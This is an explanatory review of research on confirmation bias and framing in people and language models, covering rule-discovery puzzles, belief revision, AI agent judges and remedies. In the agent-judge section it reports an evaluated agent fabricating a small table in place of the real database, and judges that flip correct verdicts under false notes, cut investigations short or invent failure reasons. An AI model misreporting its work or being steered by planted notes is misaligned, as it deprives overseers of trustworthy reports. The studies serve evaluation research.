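Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that the positive test strategy, testing cases one expects to fit, is often a good way to find a mistake. If the guess is "numbers that go up by two" but the real rule is "consecutive even numbers", the set 1, 3, 5 fits the guess but not the rule, so the answer "no" refutes the guess. Sets that do not go up by two could never refute this guess, because none of them fits the real rule either. Wason's students got into trouble because every set that fit their guesses also fit the rule he had chosen.

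Outside the laboratory, people rarely know whether their guess is too narrow or too broad. Klayman and Ha worked out which kind of test is more likely to expose an error in that situation. In a program of 1,000 functions, for example, 100 might have a security flaw. A reviewer suspects that the flawed functions are those written in a certain style. There are also 100 functions in that style, and 60 of them are flawed. If the reviewer checks a function in the suspect style, which is a positive test, there is a 40 percent chance that it is sound and the rule is refuted. Checking a function in any other style refutes the rule only if that function is flawed, and the chance of that is 40 in 900, or about 4 percent. The positive test is therefore nine times as likely to expose the error.

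More generally, if the guess covers about the right share of cases, b, then positive tests are (1 − b)/b times as likely as negative ones to refute it. Positive tests are therefore better when the thing sought makes up less than half of cases, as faults usually do. A reviewer who mostly examines suspicious passages may be testing a suspicion efficiently. The habit becomes a bias when the reviewer keeps to it where it cannot expose the error, or treats the resulting confirmations as proof.

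### Language models on the same puzzle

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eight models a version of Wason's puzzle. They tested three of them with and without a *reasoning mode*, in which the model writes out its thinking before it answers, and counted each of these three as two models, for a total of eleven. Each of the eleven played 80 games with different starting numbers and rules. In each of the 45 rounds, the model guessed the rule, proposed three numbers and learned whether the numbers fitted the true rule. A game counted as a success if any guess was right.

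The researchers used Wason's ratio but compared each set of numbers only with the model's current guess. A ratio of 0.14 means about one disconfirming test for every seven confirming ones. The table shows the three Qwen models that played in both modes.

| Model | Success, no reasoning | Success, reasoning | Ratio, no reasoning | Ratio, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
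| Qwen3 14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Reasoning raised the success rate of all three models, but their ratios fell, so the improvement did not come from a greater tendency to test against the current guess. Reasoning may have helped the models generate better rules or infer more from each answer.

Across models and prompts, however, a higher ratio was associated with a higher success rate. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, 73 percent, and a ratio of 0.66, while GPT-4o had a success rate of 11 percent and a ratio of 0.25. Failure may itself lower the ratio, because the count stops at the first correct guess and a model stuck on a wrong rule has many more rounds in which to confirm it. Prompts that encouraged counterexamples usually raised both the ratio and the success rate, which is better evidence that the tests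 affect success.

Klayman and Ha's objection also applies to this experiment. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that their hidden rules are generally broad, like Wason's, but several are narrow. One game starts with −1, −81, −91, which fits both "descending" and "all end in 1". If the real rule is "all end in 1" and the model guesses "descending", it can test 9, 5, 2. These numbers fit the guess, so the answer "no" refutes it. The ratio counts this useful test as a sign of confirmation bias, so the reasoning models' low ratios may overstate their bias.

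### Guesses that are too narrow by design

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) avoided much of this problem by using categories of words. A model might be given the names of a bat, a seabird and a tarsier, all vertebrates, when the hidden rule is "animals". Its first guess will probably be too narrow, so it can find the mistake only by trying something outside the guess, such as an insect. The model states the guess it is testing each time and can give its final answer at any point within 20 turns.

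Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat, a reasoning model, solved 75 percent of its games, and only 27 percent of its tests were positive. It ran about 2.7 disconfirming tests for each confirming one, a higher ratio than that of Wason's successful students, although the two counts differ in detail. In the models without a reasoning mode, 66 to 82 percent of tests were positive. The best of these models, DeepSeek-V3.1, solved 41 percent of its games.

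Not all language models show the habit that Wason described, and a reasoning mode does not automatically remove it. GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, two small reasoning models, solved only 12 and 21 percent of the games, fewer than any of the models without reasoning. The contrast with Jhaveri's result is weaker than it looks, because Jhaveri and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same models, whereas Bertolazzi and colleagues compared different models, which also differ in size and training.

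Bertolazzi and colleagues then checked whether negative tests were the useful ones. They had a language model classify every guess as narrower than the hidden rule, broader than it, overlapping with it or unrelated to it. For almost all the models, most guesses were too narrow, as intended. Models that relied on positive tests refuted their wrong guesses less often. Llama 4 Maverick refuted a wrong guess in 18 percent of its tests, and GPT-OSS-20B in 59 percent.

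A reviewer who never thinks of the right explanation will not find it by testing the wrong ones fairly, and the same applies to models. In 92 percent of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat failed, it had at some point proposed a rule about spelling, such as a shared first letter. Some of these proposals may have been last attempts in games it was already failing, but they still make it risky to blame every failure on confirmation bias.

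### Changing an answer when the facts change

A reviewer can search well and still weigh the results badly. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) supplied all the evidence themselves so that they could study only how models weigh it. They used made-up words so that models could not rely on remembered facts. In a simplified example, a model reads that Atools normally have wings and that Kitylu is an Atool, and correctly answers that Kitylu has wings. It then reads that Kitylu is an exception, and should change its answer to say that Kitylu does not have wings.

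The researchers compared how models responded to two kinds of new fact just after answering yes. Some facts supported the answer, so the model should have kept it, and others defeated it. The *bias gap* is the model's accuracy after supporting facts minus its accuracy after defeating ones. The table gives this gap in percentage points for conversations about rules with exceptions, like the example, and for conversations about properties that subcategories inherit from broader categories.

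| Model | Rules with exceptions | Family trees |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 1 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 25 |

When given a defeating fact in a task about rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 answered correctly only 3.5 percent of the time. Reasoning nearly closed the gap for Qwen3 32B on the same task. The measure of bias improved along with performance, unlike in the number puzzle, perhaps because the model only had to work through facts it had already been given.

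A large gap does not necessarily mean that a model favours evidence that supports its answer. A model that has just answered yes should repeat that answer after a supporting fact and change it after a defeating fact, so a program that always repeated its last answer without reading anything would have a gap of 100. To separate this inertia from confirmation bias, the researchers would also need to score turns on which a model has just answered no and a new fact makes yes correct.

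Some models had clearly read the new fact. On rules with exceptions, Sadhu and colleagues also asked whether each fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini labelled 95 percent of the defeating facts as weakening, yet gave the right new answer after only 20 percent of them. But it kept its first answer in only 2 percent of the conversations where the right answer changed, so it may often have revised late or moved to "unknown", which counts as an error.

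The order of the questions also affected the results. When the researchers asked about the effect of the new fact first, Gemma 4 31B labelled 26 percent of the defeating facts correctly instead of 97 percent, and the gap for Qwen3 32B without reasoning rose from 67 to 82 points. Such large changes make it hard to treat the gap as a fixed trait of a model. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether people would do better on the same conversations.

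### A false note to an agent judge

Agent judges both search for evidence and weigh it. Brown and colleagues had four of them assess whether another AI agent had completed its task. The tasks came from five collections covering databases, files, web research, command-line work and software bug fixes. As described earlier, each judge assessed every item three times without the expert's note and three times with it, and the note always contradicted the judge's own verdict.

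The table shows the harmful flip rate, the percentage of correct verdicts that became wrong with the note.

| Judge | Databases | Files | Web research | Commands | Software repairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48 | 40 | 36 | 39 | 37 | 40 |
| Qwen3 235B | 77 | 57 | 14 | 33 | 12 | 39 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 48 | 29 | 6 | 14 | 36 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 10 | 27 | 18 | 3 | 17 |

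Brown and colleagues' headline figure of "up to 40%" matches the average for Opus 4.7, which their paper sometimes calls Opus 4.6. Some figures for a single model on a single collection are higher, but the 77 percent for Qwen3 on databases represents only 36 of 47 verdicts. Sonnet's 3 percent on software repairs may make it look better than it is, because Sonnet also produced the work under review in that collection and the one on commands.

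Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without a note, at 76 percent. If the note appeared only where it was false, its accuracy would fall to 47 percent, the lowest of the four. How accurate a judge is without a note therefore doesn't predict how well it will keep to a right answer when it sees a false one.

The judges did not simply copy the note. It always contradicted their own verdict, so it was correct whenever they had been wrong. Across all tasks, Opus gave up 65 percent of its wrong verdicts and 38 percent of its right ones. Sonnet gave up 33 percent of its wrong verdicts and 11 percent of its right ones. This difference suggests that the judges' own evidence still influenced them. When every item carried the note, Sonnet's overall accuracy stayed at 75 percent, while Opus's fell to 62 percent.

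A much weaker note also had an effect. Its author admitted to having "only skimmed" the work and thought the agent might not have finished. Averaged over all the judges and collections, 11 percent of correct verdicts flipped after weak notes, compared with 31 percent after the expert's note. Some of the 11 percent must be ordinary variation between runs, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the two notes.

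In a separate test, Brown and colleagues varied the source and wording of a note while holding the reviewed work fixed, which nobody had done in the studies of human peer reviewers. Sonnet read records of failed tasks and marked which errors from a list they contained. It then read a note saying that every error on the list was present. Sonnet marked 80 percent of the errors it had previously left unmarked when the note was attributed to a domain expert, 54 percent when it was attributed to an automated checker, and 38 percent when it was attributed to an earlier LLM judge. When the note attributed to the automated checker used the word "definitely", Sonnet marked 62 percent, compared with 22 percent when it used "possibly".

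This is good support for the prediction that confident and credible sources have more influence, at least for one model. But the sources' order of influence may not match their real reliability. An automated checker can be more dependable than an expert for checking whether all the rows of a table arrived. Even the note from an earlier LLM judge had a considerable effect, and a note with no source produced 62 percent.

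The results give less support to the prediction about ambiguity. Brown and colleagues suggest that verdicts flip less often when a judge can run a decisive test, as with software repairs. That was true of Sonnet and Qwen3, but GPT-OSS flipped six times as often on software repairs as on web research, where the evidence is usually more ambiguous. The researchers did not measure how clear the evidence was for each item, so the collections are only a rough proxy for ambiguity.

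### Stopping early, inventing support and giving way

Brown and colleagues' panel of language models sorted the harmful flips into three types.

*Under-investigation* is a form of biased search. In one task, an agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 and analysed that instead. Without a note, the judge looked up the size of the real tables, discovered the substitution and rated the work 25 percent complete. When told in a note that the work was definitely complete, the judge stopped after 11 actions instead of 30, never opened the real tables and rated the work 95 percent complete. It had noticed that the agent seemed to have created its own data, but called this a minor concern.

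*Hallucination*, in this study, means inventing a fact or a requirement to support the flip. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly by size, but its note described the agent as having failed. The judge then decided that the official check must use a different folder, although its own command had shown that the folder was correct. This error belongs to the interpretation stage, but it goes beyond reading an ambiguous fact unfavorably. The judge made up a reason for failure, much as some code reviewers described bugs that did not exist.

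*Over-trust* covers both deference and biased interpretation in Nickerson's sense. The database migration mentioned near the start is a case of deference. The judge confirmed all 200 rows and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, then deferred to the expert. In another case, an agent had named a Wikipedia page in a footnote without giving its address. The judge accepted the footnote as good enough in all three runs without a note, but treated it as a reason to fail the work in all three runs with a note of failure. This is biased interpretation, because the judge had the same fact each time and gave it a different weight.

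Brown and colleagues recognise the second kind, which they call evidence re-weighting, but do not report how much of the over-trust it accounts for. An unknown share of the over-trust is therefore confirmation bias in the strict sense.

The panel's labels call for some caution, because they matched human labels in only 74 percent of the cases checked. Three people independently classified 97 of the harmful flips from all four judges, and their majority labels were 73 percent over-trust, 18 percent under-investigation and 9 percent hallucination. The panel labeled 26 of these cases as hallucination, compared with 9 for the people. Over-trust was the most common failure under both methods, so a biased search seems to explain only a minority of the flips.

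The Claude judges reached the wrong verdict more often when they took more steps with the note in view, though the correlations were weak (0.21 and 0.23). For the other two judges, longer investigations were associated with fewer flips. Brown and colleagues conclude that asking the Claude judges to look harder would not help, but their data cannot establish this because the experiment did not set how long each investigation ran. Difficult items take longer and leave more room for doubt, and a judge may also keep looking because its findings contradict the expert.

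A note sometimes improved the judge's search. One agent claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, but the website blocked the judge from opening the list. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the work. With a note of failure, it found an archived copy, saw that the film was missing and correctly failed the work. In about a third of the verdicts that a note corrected, the judge made a new and decisive check of this kind.

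In these examples, a note of failure made the judge search harder and a note of success made it stop sooner. The human experiments on cues did not settle whether a cue alone can produce such uneven scrutiny. It evidently can in agent judges, though Brown and colleagues do not report how often each effect occurred.

### False reports of failure and of success

In four of the five collections, false notes of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false notes of success did. The table pools results from the four judges.

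| Tasks | Correct passes flipped by a false note of failure | Correct fails flipped by a false note of success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Commands | 28% | 5% |
| Software repairs | 21% | 36% |

Liu and Gao found the opposite in models that reviewed code, where false assurances did the harm. The conflict is only partial, because false notes of success also did more harm than false notes of failure when the agent judges assessed software repairs, which are code too. In the other four collections combined, false notes of failure did more harm to every judge, so no single model is responsible for that pattern.

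The two experiments also differ in whether the false claim replaced true information. Liu and Gao replaced true warnings with false assurances, and losing the warnings may have caused some of the harm, whereas Brown and colleagues removed nothing.

How easily a judge can refute a claim may explain more. A judge can dismiss a note that the agent left "some" requirements unmet only by confirming every requirement, and any doubtful detail, such as the footnote without an address, prevents the judge from ruling it out. A judge can refute a note that the agent met all its requirements by finding one failure. Dorst's point about searching for flaws also applies here, since a correct fail usually rests on a definite fault, while a correct pass rests only on not having found one.

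Liu and Gao's false alarms were much easier to refute, because they concerned checks at particular places in the code. The same explanation fits software repairs. Brown and colleagues point out that the records of these repairs often include tests that the agent's repair passed, so a judge can quickly refute a false report of failure. A false report of success is harder to refute, because the judge has to find a fault that those tests missed.

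This explanation was proposed after the results were known. When Liu and Gao told a model to verify each claim, it refuted false assurances almost as often as false alarms, which counts against the explanation. Brown and colleagues suspect that the judges' training data may have included some of the software repairs. The reversal on code could therefore have several causes, and no experiment has yet given the same judges both a general verdict and a claim about a particular line for the same code.

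## Direct comparisons of people and models

Most comparisons so far have compared an experiment on people with a separate one on models that used different material and scoring. A few studies have given people and models the same items. Even when they give the same answers, they may reach them in different ways. A person may gamble to avoid a sure loss because losses hurt, while a model may pick the same gamble because its training text describes people doing so.

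### Product reviews with an added clause

*Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky, 2025) used 1,000 statements from Amazon reviews, half clearly positive and half clearly negative. GPT-4 added a clause with the opposite sentiment to each, such as a complaint about the price after "I love it!" Five people and eleven models then judged whether each new statement was positive or negative overall. A judgement that matched the sentiment of the added clause instead of the original statement counted as a *sentiment shift*.

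Models tended to shift on the same statements as people. The correlation between human and model shifts was 0.52 for GPT-3.5, 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for GPT-5-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. No model had a lower correlation than GPT-3.5. People and ten of the eleven models also shifted more often when a positive clause accompanied a negative statement than when a negative clause accompanied a positive one.

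A correlation of 0.61 means that the model's answers account for about 37 percent of the variation in the human ones. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because five people are too few to establish how readers in general respond to a statement. But some of the disagreement followed a pattern, which Lior and colleagues examined using statements on which all five people agreed and GPT-5-mini took the opposite view. When a reviewer loved a product but found it too expensive, people treated the price as a small reservation, while the model called the review negative. When a statement about the trauma of childhood abuse went on to mention resilience and growth, people read it as hopeful and the model did not. People and models can therefore shift on many of the same statements but weigh the parts of a statement differently.

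Online workers might have used a language model to do the labelling, which would make people and models look more alike than they are. As a check, eight graduate students labelled 160 statements without AI help. Their labels agreed slightly more with the models' than with the other people's, so AI-written answers probably don't explain the similarity.

The study is less informative about bias because the added clause is new information, so the two versions are not logically equivalent. A high price is a fair reason to think less of a product, so neither the people nor the models were wrong.

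### Moral dilemmas

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports that some biases were stronger in models than in people. The researchers asked models to advise on moral dilemmas or to answer as a person would. In their first study, they compared the models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of 285 people chosen to represent the US population.

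People often prefer doing nothing to acting, even when acting would do more good. This is called *omission bias*, and it was stronger in the models. Unlike people, most models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. A model that answers "no" when asked whether to report a colleague's misconduct may also answer "no" when asked whether to keep quiet about it, which is the opposite advice. According to PsyPost, the models showed both biases again on more everyday dilemmas, where the human participants showed neither.

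The "no" bias is the best evidence in these comparisons that models don't just reproduce what people do. It resembles the OpenAI judges' tendency to answer no to opposite questions about the same text. A reviewer with this tendency could deny both that a paper is flawed and that it is sound.

The size of any gap between people and models depends on the format of the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgements. They conclude that earlier claims about how closely models match people on such tasks do not hold up. Cheung and colleagues' result is more reliable than most because they deliberately varied the wording, although the models they tested are now old.

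### Gains and losses with more to read

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested whether extra information makes wording matter less. They used four scenarios: an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. As in the disease problem, each offered a choice between a guarantee of keeping a third of what was at risk and a gamble on keeping everything or nothing. Seven cards per scenario gave details such as the cost, reliability and worst case of each option. In some runs the model had to choose without seeing any cards, and in others it could first open up to two, three or four cards.

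The *framing gap* is how much more often, in percentage points, a model chose the safe option when a scenario was worded in terms of gains than when it was worded in terms of losses. Every scenario appeared in both wordings, and each figure in the table is based on about 120 choices per wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
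| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

With no cards, the wording had a large effect on every model. The gap was smaller in 17 of the 18 cells with cards, but only two were reliably under the 10-point threshold that Chandramouli and Gernand had set in advance. In Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini, the gap grew again between two cards and four.

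Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble, so the results may not mean that models rely less on wording once they know more. Under gain wording, the models with cards already chose the safe option at least 96 percent of the time, so further reasons for caution could change only their choices under loss wording. That would close the gap between the two wordings even if the models were as sensitive to wording as before. The prompt also changed, from one step without cards to two steps with them. Cards that favoured each option equally would give a fairer test.

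The researchers also gave the original scenarios and the same cards to 198 students, who decided for themselves how many to open. When students opened at most one card, they chose the safe option in 69 percent of decisions about gains and 49 percent of decisions about losses. When they opened more, their choices showed no clear difference between gains and losses. The gap of 19 points (before rounding) is smaller than any of the models' gaps without cards, but it is not comparable to them because the students always saw the outbreak and the fund first, described as gains, and the storm and the wildfire last, described as losses. By then many students had mostly stopped reading the cards. They opened at most one in 54 percent of the loss decisions, compared with 28 percent of the gain decisions. Wording, topic and fatigue could all have contributed to the gap.

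### Reasoning models and calculation

Models trained to reason at length may be much less sensitive to wording. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same choices between gambles for money. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 barely reacted to whether the gambles involved gains or losses. Conversational models, which answer without long reasoning, reacted more than people did.

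People and the reasoning models were about equally steady when gains became losses, but they chose quite differently. Ge and colleagues compared both people and models with a hypothetical chooser who always takes the option with the higher average payoff. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated with this chooser's at 0.86 or more, and people's at only 0.14. No leading model of either type correlated with people above 0.42. Similar steadiness therefore doesn't mean that people and reasoning models reach their decisions in the same way.

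The result does not fully apply to the disease problem. In Ge and colleagues' gambles, one option had the better average payoff, so a model that calculates can find an answer that doesn't depend on wording. In the disease problem, the two options are equal on average, so calculating the averages doesn't settle the choice. Ge and colleagues' measure also counts a chooser as consistent if it prefers one option when the sums are winnings and the other when they are losses. This suggests that their loss version changed the outcomes themselves and so did not test framing in the strict sense.

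Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models and switched off Gemini's reasoning. Running their scenarios on the same models with reasoning on and off would show whether reasoning closes the gap when the answer can't be calculated.

### Models that have read the experiments

Most people in a psychology experiment have never heard of it, but a language model's training text probably included many descriptions of the famous experiments and their results. Researchers use the term *contamination* when the training text included a test or a description of it. A contaminated model may choose the risky option when the outcomes are described as deaths because that is the published finding.

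There is weak evidence of this in the card study. After opening cards, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were still sensitive to wording mainly in the outbreak scenario, which was the closest to the textbook example. Without that scenario, their gaps fell to between 0 and 3 points. But the outbreak scenario was also the only one that mentioned deaths, which may have contributed to the difference.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested the open model gpt-oss-120B. Some prompts named the psychological effect under study, while others presented the same task as routine work. Bose used both the textbook disease scenario and an invented one about a logistics failure. The figures below are the share of responses choosing the sure option under gain wording minus the share under loss wording. For people, the difference is about 0.50.

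| Scenario | Effect not named | Effect named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook disease outbreak | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Invented logistics failure | 0.02 | 0.79 |

The model nearly always chose the sure option under both gain and loss wording when the prompt did not name the framing effect. When the prompt did name it, the model chose the sure option in the textbook scenario 99 percent of the time under gain wording and 38 percent under loss wording. An experimenter who ran only the second version would have reported a strong bias similar to that seen in people.

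The effect was smaller in the textbook scenario, whereas simple recall of the published percentages should have made it larger. More likely, the model has learned what a framing experiment is supposed to find and applies this to new material. The name may also have worked as an instruction to respond to framing. Bose proposes separating these explanations by giving a task the wrong name and seeing which effect appears, but has not yet run this test. The study used one model for framing and one scenario for each row of the table, so the difference between the rows deserves little weight.

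Naming the experiment in the prompt changed some effects more than others. Bose also tested *conformity*, in which several scripted participants give the same plainly wrong answer before the model replies. On the textbook version, gpt-oss-120B followed them 83 percent of the time when the prompt named the experiment and never when it did not. Two Llama models hardly ever followed the group in either case. Naming made almost no difference to anchoring. Anchors did not affect the model's answers about facts it had learned, but it copied them almost exactly for invented quantities, about which it had no other information.

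A model may also refer to psychology in its reasoning without answering differently. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), a study of illusions about time, found that 386 of 1,000 reasoning texts from Qwen3-32B appealed to psychological research or named a theory. The model chose what the researchers call the experimental option in 80.7 percent of those cases and 81.7 percent of the others.

Contamination is therefore a serious alternative explanation whenever a model reproduces a classic result. It explains the "no" bias poorly, because that bias is not a classic human result. It also does not easily explain the large gaps that Chandramouli and Gernand found in scenarios about money and equipment, unless the models recognised the familiar structure of the choice.

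### Pretraining or later training

In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers then *fine-tune* the model on examples of instructions and good answers, and often on people's preferences between answers, which rewards it for giving answers people approve of. Either stage could introduce a bias.

Human text is an obvious possible source of the biases that models share with people. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that cognitive biases are harder to remove from training data than social biases because they are pervasive in language. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, report that people and models both tend to blame driverless cars, and suggest that models may learn such judgements from what people write. A shared bias fits this explanation but doesn't prove it,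 since later training also uses human writing and human preferences.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether a model's biases come mainly from pretraining or from fine-tuning. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had fine-tuned them on different sets of instructions. They trained each model on each set three times, with different random settings, and scored the results on 32 biases, including framing and anchoring. Biases should be similar among models that shared a set of instructions if fine-tuning was the main source, and among models that shared a pretrained starting point if pretraining was.

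The models' starting point mattered more than their instruction set. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well a grouping fits, grouping the models by starting point scored 0.10, grouping them by instruction set scored 0.03, and grouping them at random scored 0.01. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. But 0.10 is a weak fit, so much of the variation had other causes.

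The title's word "planted" also needs care, because the models showed little bias of some kinds before fine-tuning. On one test of *belief bias*, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, T5 went from −0.03 before fine-tuning to 0.50 after. OLMo moved in the opposite direction, from 0.04 to −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instructions, most of the models kept the direction of their starting point. Pretraining seems to have set the direction of the bias, and fine-tuning made it visible.

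The design doesn't separate the effect of the human text used in pretraining from the effects of model size and structure, because OLMo and T5 differ in all three. The models are also small and old. To save money, the researchers used a fine-tuning method that changes only a limited part of the model, which could understate the effect of the instructions, although this didn't apply to the Llama and Mistral versions. The main experiment swapped sets of instructions, so it didn't test the effect of training on people's preferences.

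Other evidence suggests that later training plays a larger role. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that fine-tuning probably produced the omission and "no" biases. 404 Media quotes their suggestion that the biases come from training models to behave as companies and users think a chatbot should. This is plausible for omission bias, because advising someone to do nothing can seem cautious. It is less clear why training for approval would favour "no", since sycophancy usually makes models agree. The comparison also can't show whether the biases come from learning to please people or from learning to follow instructions.

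Ge and colleagues found that training after pretraining can also make choices more stable. Of two versions of Olmo-3-7B built on the same pretrained model, the one trained to reason chose much more like the payoff-maximising chooser than the conversational one did. When the researchers tested the models after each stage of fine-tuning, they found no systematic effect of the stage that trains on preferences between answers. They suspect that the two versions diverged earlier, when they learned from worked examples. There is therefore little sign that training towards approval makes models' choices between gambles less stable.

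These findings conflict less than the paper's title suggests, because Itzhak and colleagues swapped two sets of general instructions, which are more alike than conversation and mathematical reasoning are. A small change in fine-tuning may leave most of a model's biases in place, while a large one can remove some and create others.

### Wording as a hint

A model may also respond to wording because wording often reveals what the user means, which is Sher and McKenzie's leakage argument applied to models. Developers train models to work out what a user wants from a short request, so a model that treats every choice of words as a clue is doing roughly what its training rewarded. Holmes and colleagues point out that even researchers who study people often ignore such inferences when they try to explain why framing effects vary.

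The outbreak scenario shows how hard it is to exclude differences in meaning between versions. In one version, 200 of 600 people will be saved, with no mention of the other 400. In the other, 400 will die. A careful reader might take the first to mean that at least 200 will live, in which case the versions are not equivalent.

A simple test would be to tell people and models that a coin toss decided the wording. The wording would then carry no information about the writer's opinion, so any remaining framing gap would need another explanation. The scenario would also have to state both the lives saved and the deaths. None of these comparisons appears to have included such a test.

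### Looking inside the model

Researchers can inspect a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input, to tell biased conditions from control conditions. Their first probe was right more than 99 percent of the time, but this was because only the control prompts contained an instruction to think carefully, and the probe had learned to detect it.

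In a second design, both prompts contained guidance. One encouraged the model to trust a mental shortcut, and the other warned against it. The new probes averaged 97.8 percent. This design is a better control, but the guidance still differs in meaning between the two prompts, so the probes may again have detected the prompt's advice rather than a bias in the model's judgement.

Huang and colleagues then subtracted the pattern thought to represent bias from the model's activations as it answered, a technique called *steering*. Their measure of biased answers fell by 26 to 32 percent. But subtracting a random pattern worked almost as well, with the learned patterns ahead by only 1.6 percent. A pattern learned from one family of biases also worked about as well on the others. Much of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model in general. The experiment did not cover confirmation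 bias.

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which framing changes a decision. They rewrote moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas for three small models, aiming to keep the facts the same. Retelling a scenario to stress a particular value reversed 36 to 47 percent of decisions on average, depending on the model. Plain paraphrases also reversed 18 to 22 percent, so framing doesn't account for all the reversals. Some retellings also seem to change more than the presentation. In one, a post with a harmful ideology becomes a contested idea that opens a debate.

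A model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and the researchers estimated which answer each layer favoured. Cases where the decision flipped differed from the rest mainly in the middle and late layers. This is partly true by definition, because a flip is a change in the final answer and must be visible by the last layer. The method shows where the change becomes readable, but not what causes it. Neither study compared the models with people, so neither can show that models and people share a process.

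### What a matched experiment would need

None of these tasks is expert review. Judging a product review, a moral dilemma or a gamble takes no professional training, and the material contains no hidden faults for a reviewer to find. Most of the tasks have no correct answer that the researchers could establish independently. The human participants were students, online workers and members of the public. A cue might have quite a different effect on specialists searching a long document.

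A matched experiment would give experts and models the same new material, written after the models' training ended, with faults planted in half of it. Code would be the easiest choice, because tests can confirm which items are faulty. Each item would appear with no note, with a neutral note, with a note suggesting it is faulty and with a note suggesting it is sound, and experts and models would see the same wording. Models could judge every version, but each expert would have to see only one version of each item, assigned at random. Both would need the same tools, instructions and answer choices, and a record of what they opened would show whether a note had narrowed their search. Neither the prompt nor the invitation should mention bias.

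The main obstacle is recruiting enough experts. Suppose experts find 60 percent of faults without a note and 50 percent with a reassuring one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop, a study would need about 390 verdicts on faulty items in each condition. If each expert judged ten faulty items and ten sound ones, testing a single note would take about 78 experts, and more if they differed widely in skill.

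## Trials of remedies in people and models

Trials of remedies can help explain why a cue changes a verdict. If verdicts return to normal when an editor removes a rejection note, the note caused the change. If the note stays but reviewers resist it after listing reasons the paper might be good, one-sided reading was probably part of the problem. These inferences are uncertain because a remedy can also work by pushing verdicts the other way. For example, a stern reminder about missed faults might cancel the effect of an approving note without improving how reviewers read the paper.

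### Hiding the authors

Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested this practice at the web search conference mentioned earlier by sending each paper to four reviewers, two of whom could see the authors' names. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for famous authors, 1.58 for top universities and 2.10 for top companies. A multiplier of 1.63 turns an even chance into a 62 percent chance.

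Both pairs of reviewers read the same papers, so the result can't be due to famous authors writing better papers. But nobody knew how good the papers were, so the trial doesn't show which pair judged more accurately.

A three-year randomised trial by the British Ecological Society also found less bias when reviewers did not know who the authors were, according to *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds a three-year trial*. The benefit may depend on the setting. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) describes a large field study of conference submissions, with more complicated results than many people expect.

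Deleting a name from a model's prompt is easy, but the model may still recognise a published article. Cues inside the material, such as program comments that falsely claim the code is safe, are harder to remove. Liu and Gao cite work by Wu and Nita-Rotaru, who found that separating code from comments a model can't verify protected the model better than telling it to distrust the comments.

An earlier score or label is usually easy to leave out, and Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend doing so when it is irrelevant and the workflow allows it. In their experiment, GPT-4.1 corrected about twice as many of an older model's errors when it was not given that model's labels.

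Removing a cue does not always restore the verdict, though. When Liu and Gao deleted all assurances from deepseek-chat's notes, including the false ones, the model found no more vulnerable functions than before. If the false assurances alone had done the harm, deleting them should have helped. The result fits the earlier suggestion that part of the harm came from losing the true warnings that the false assurances had replaced.

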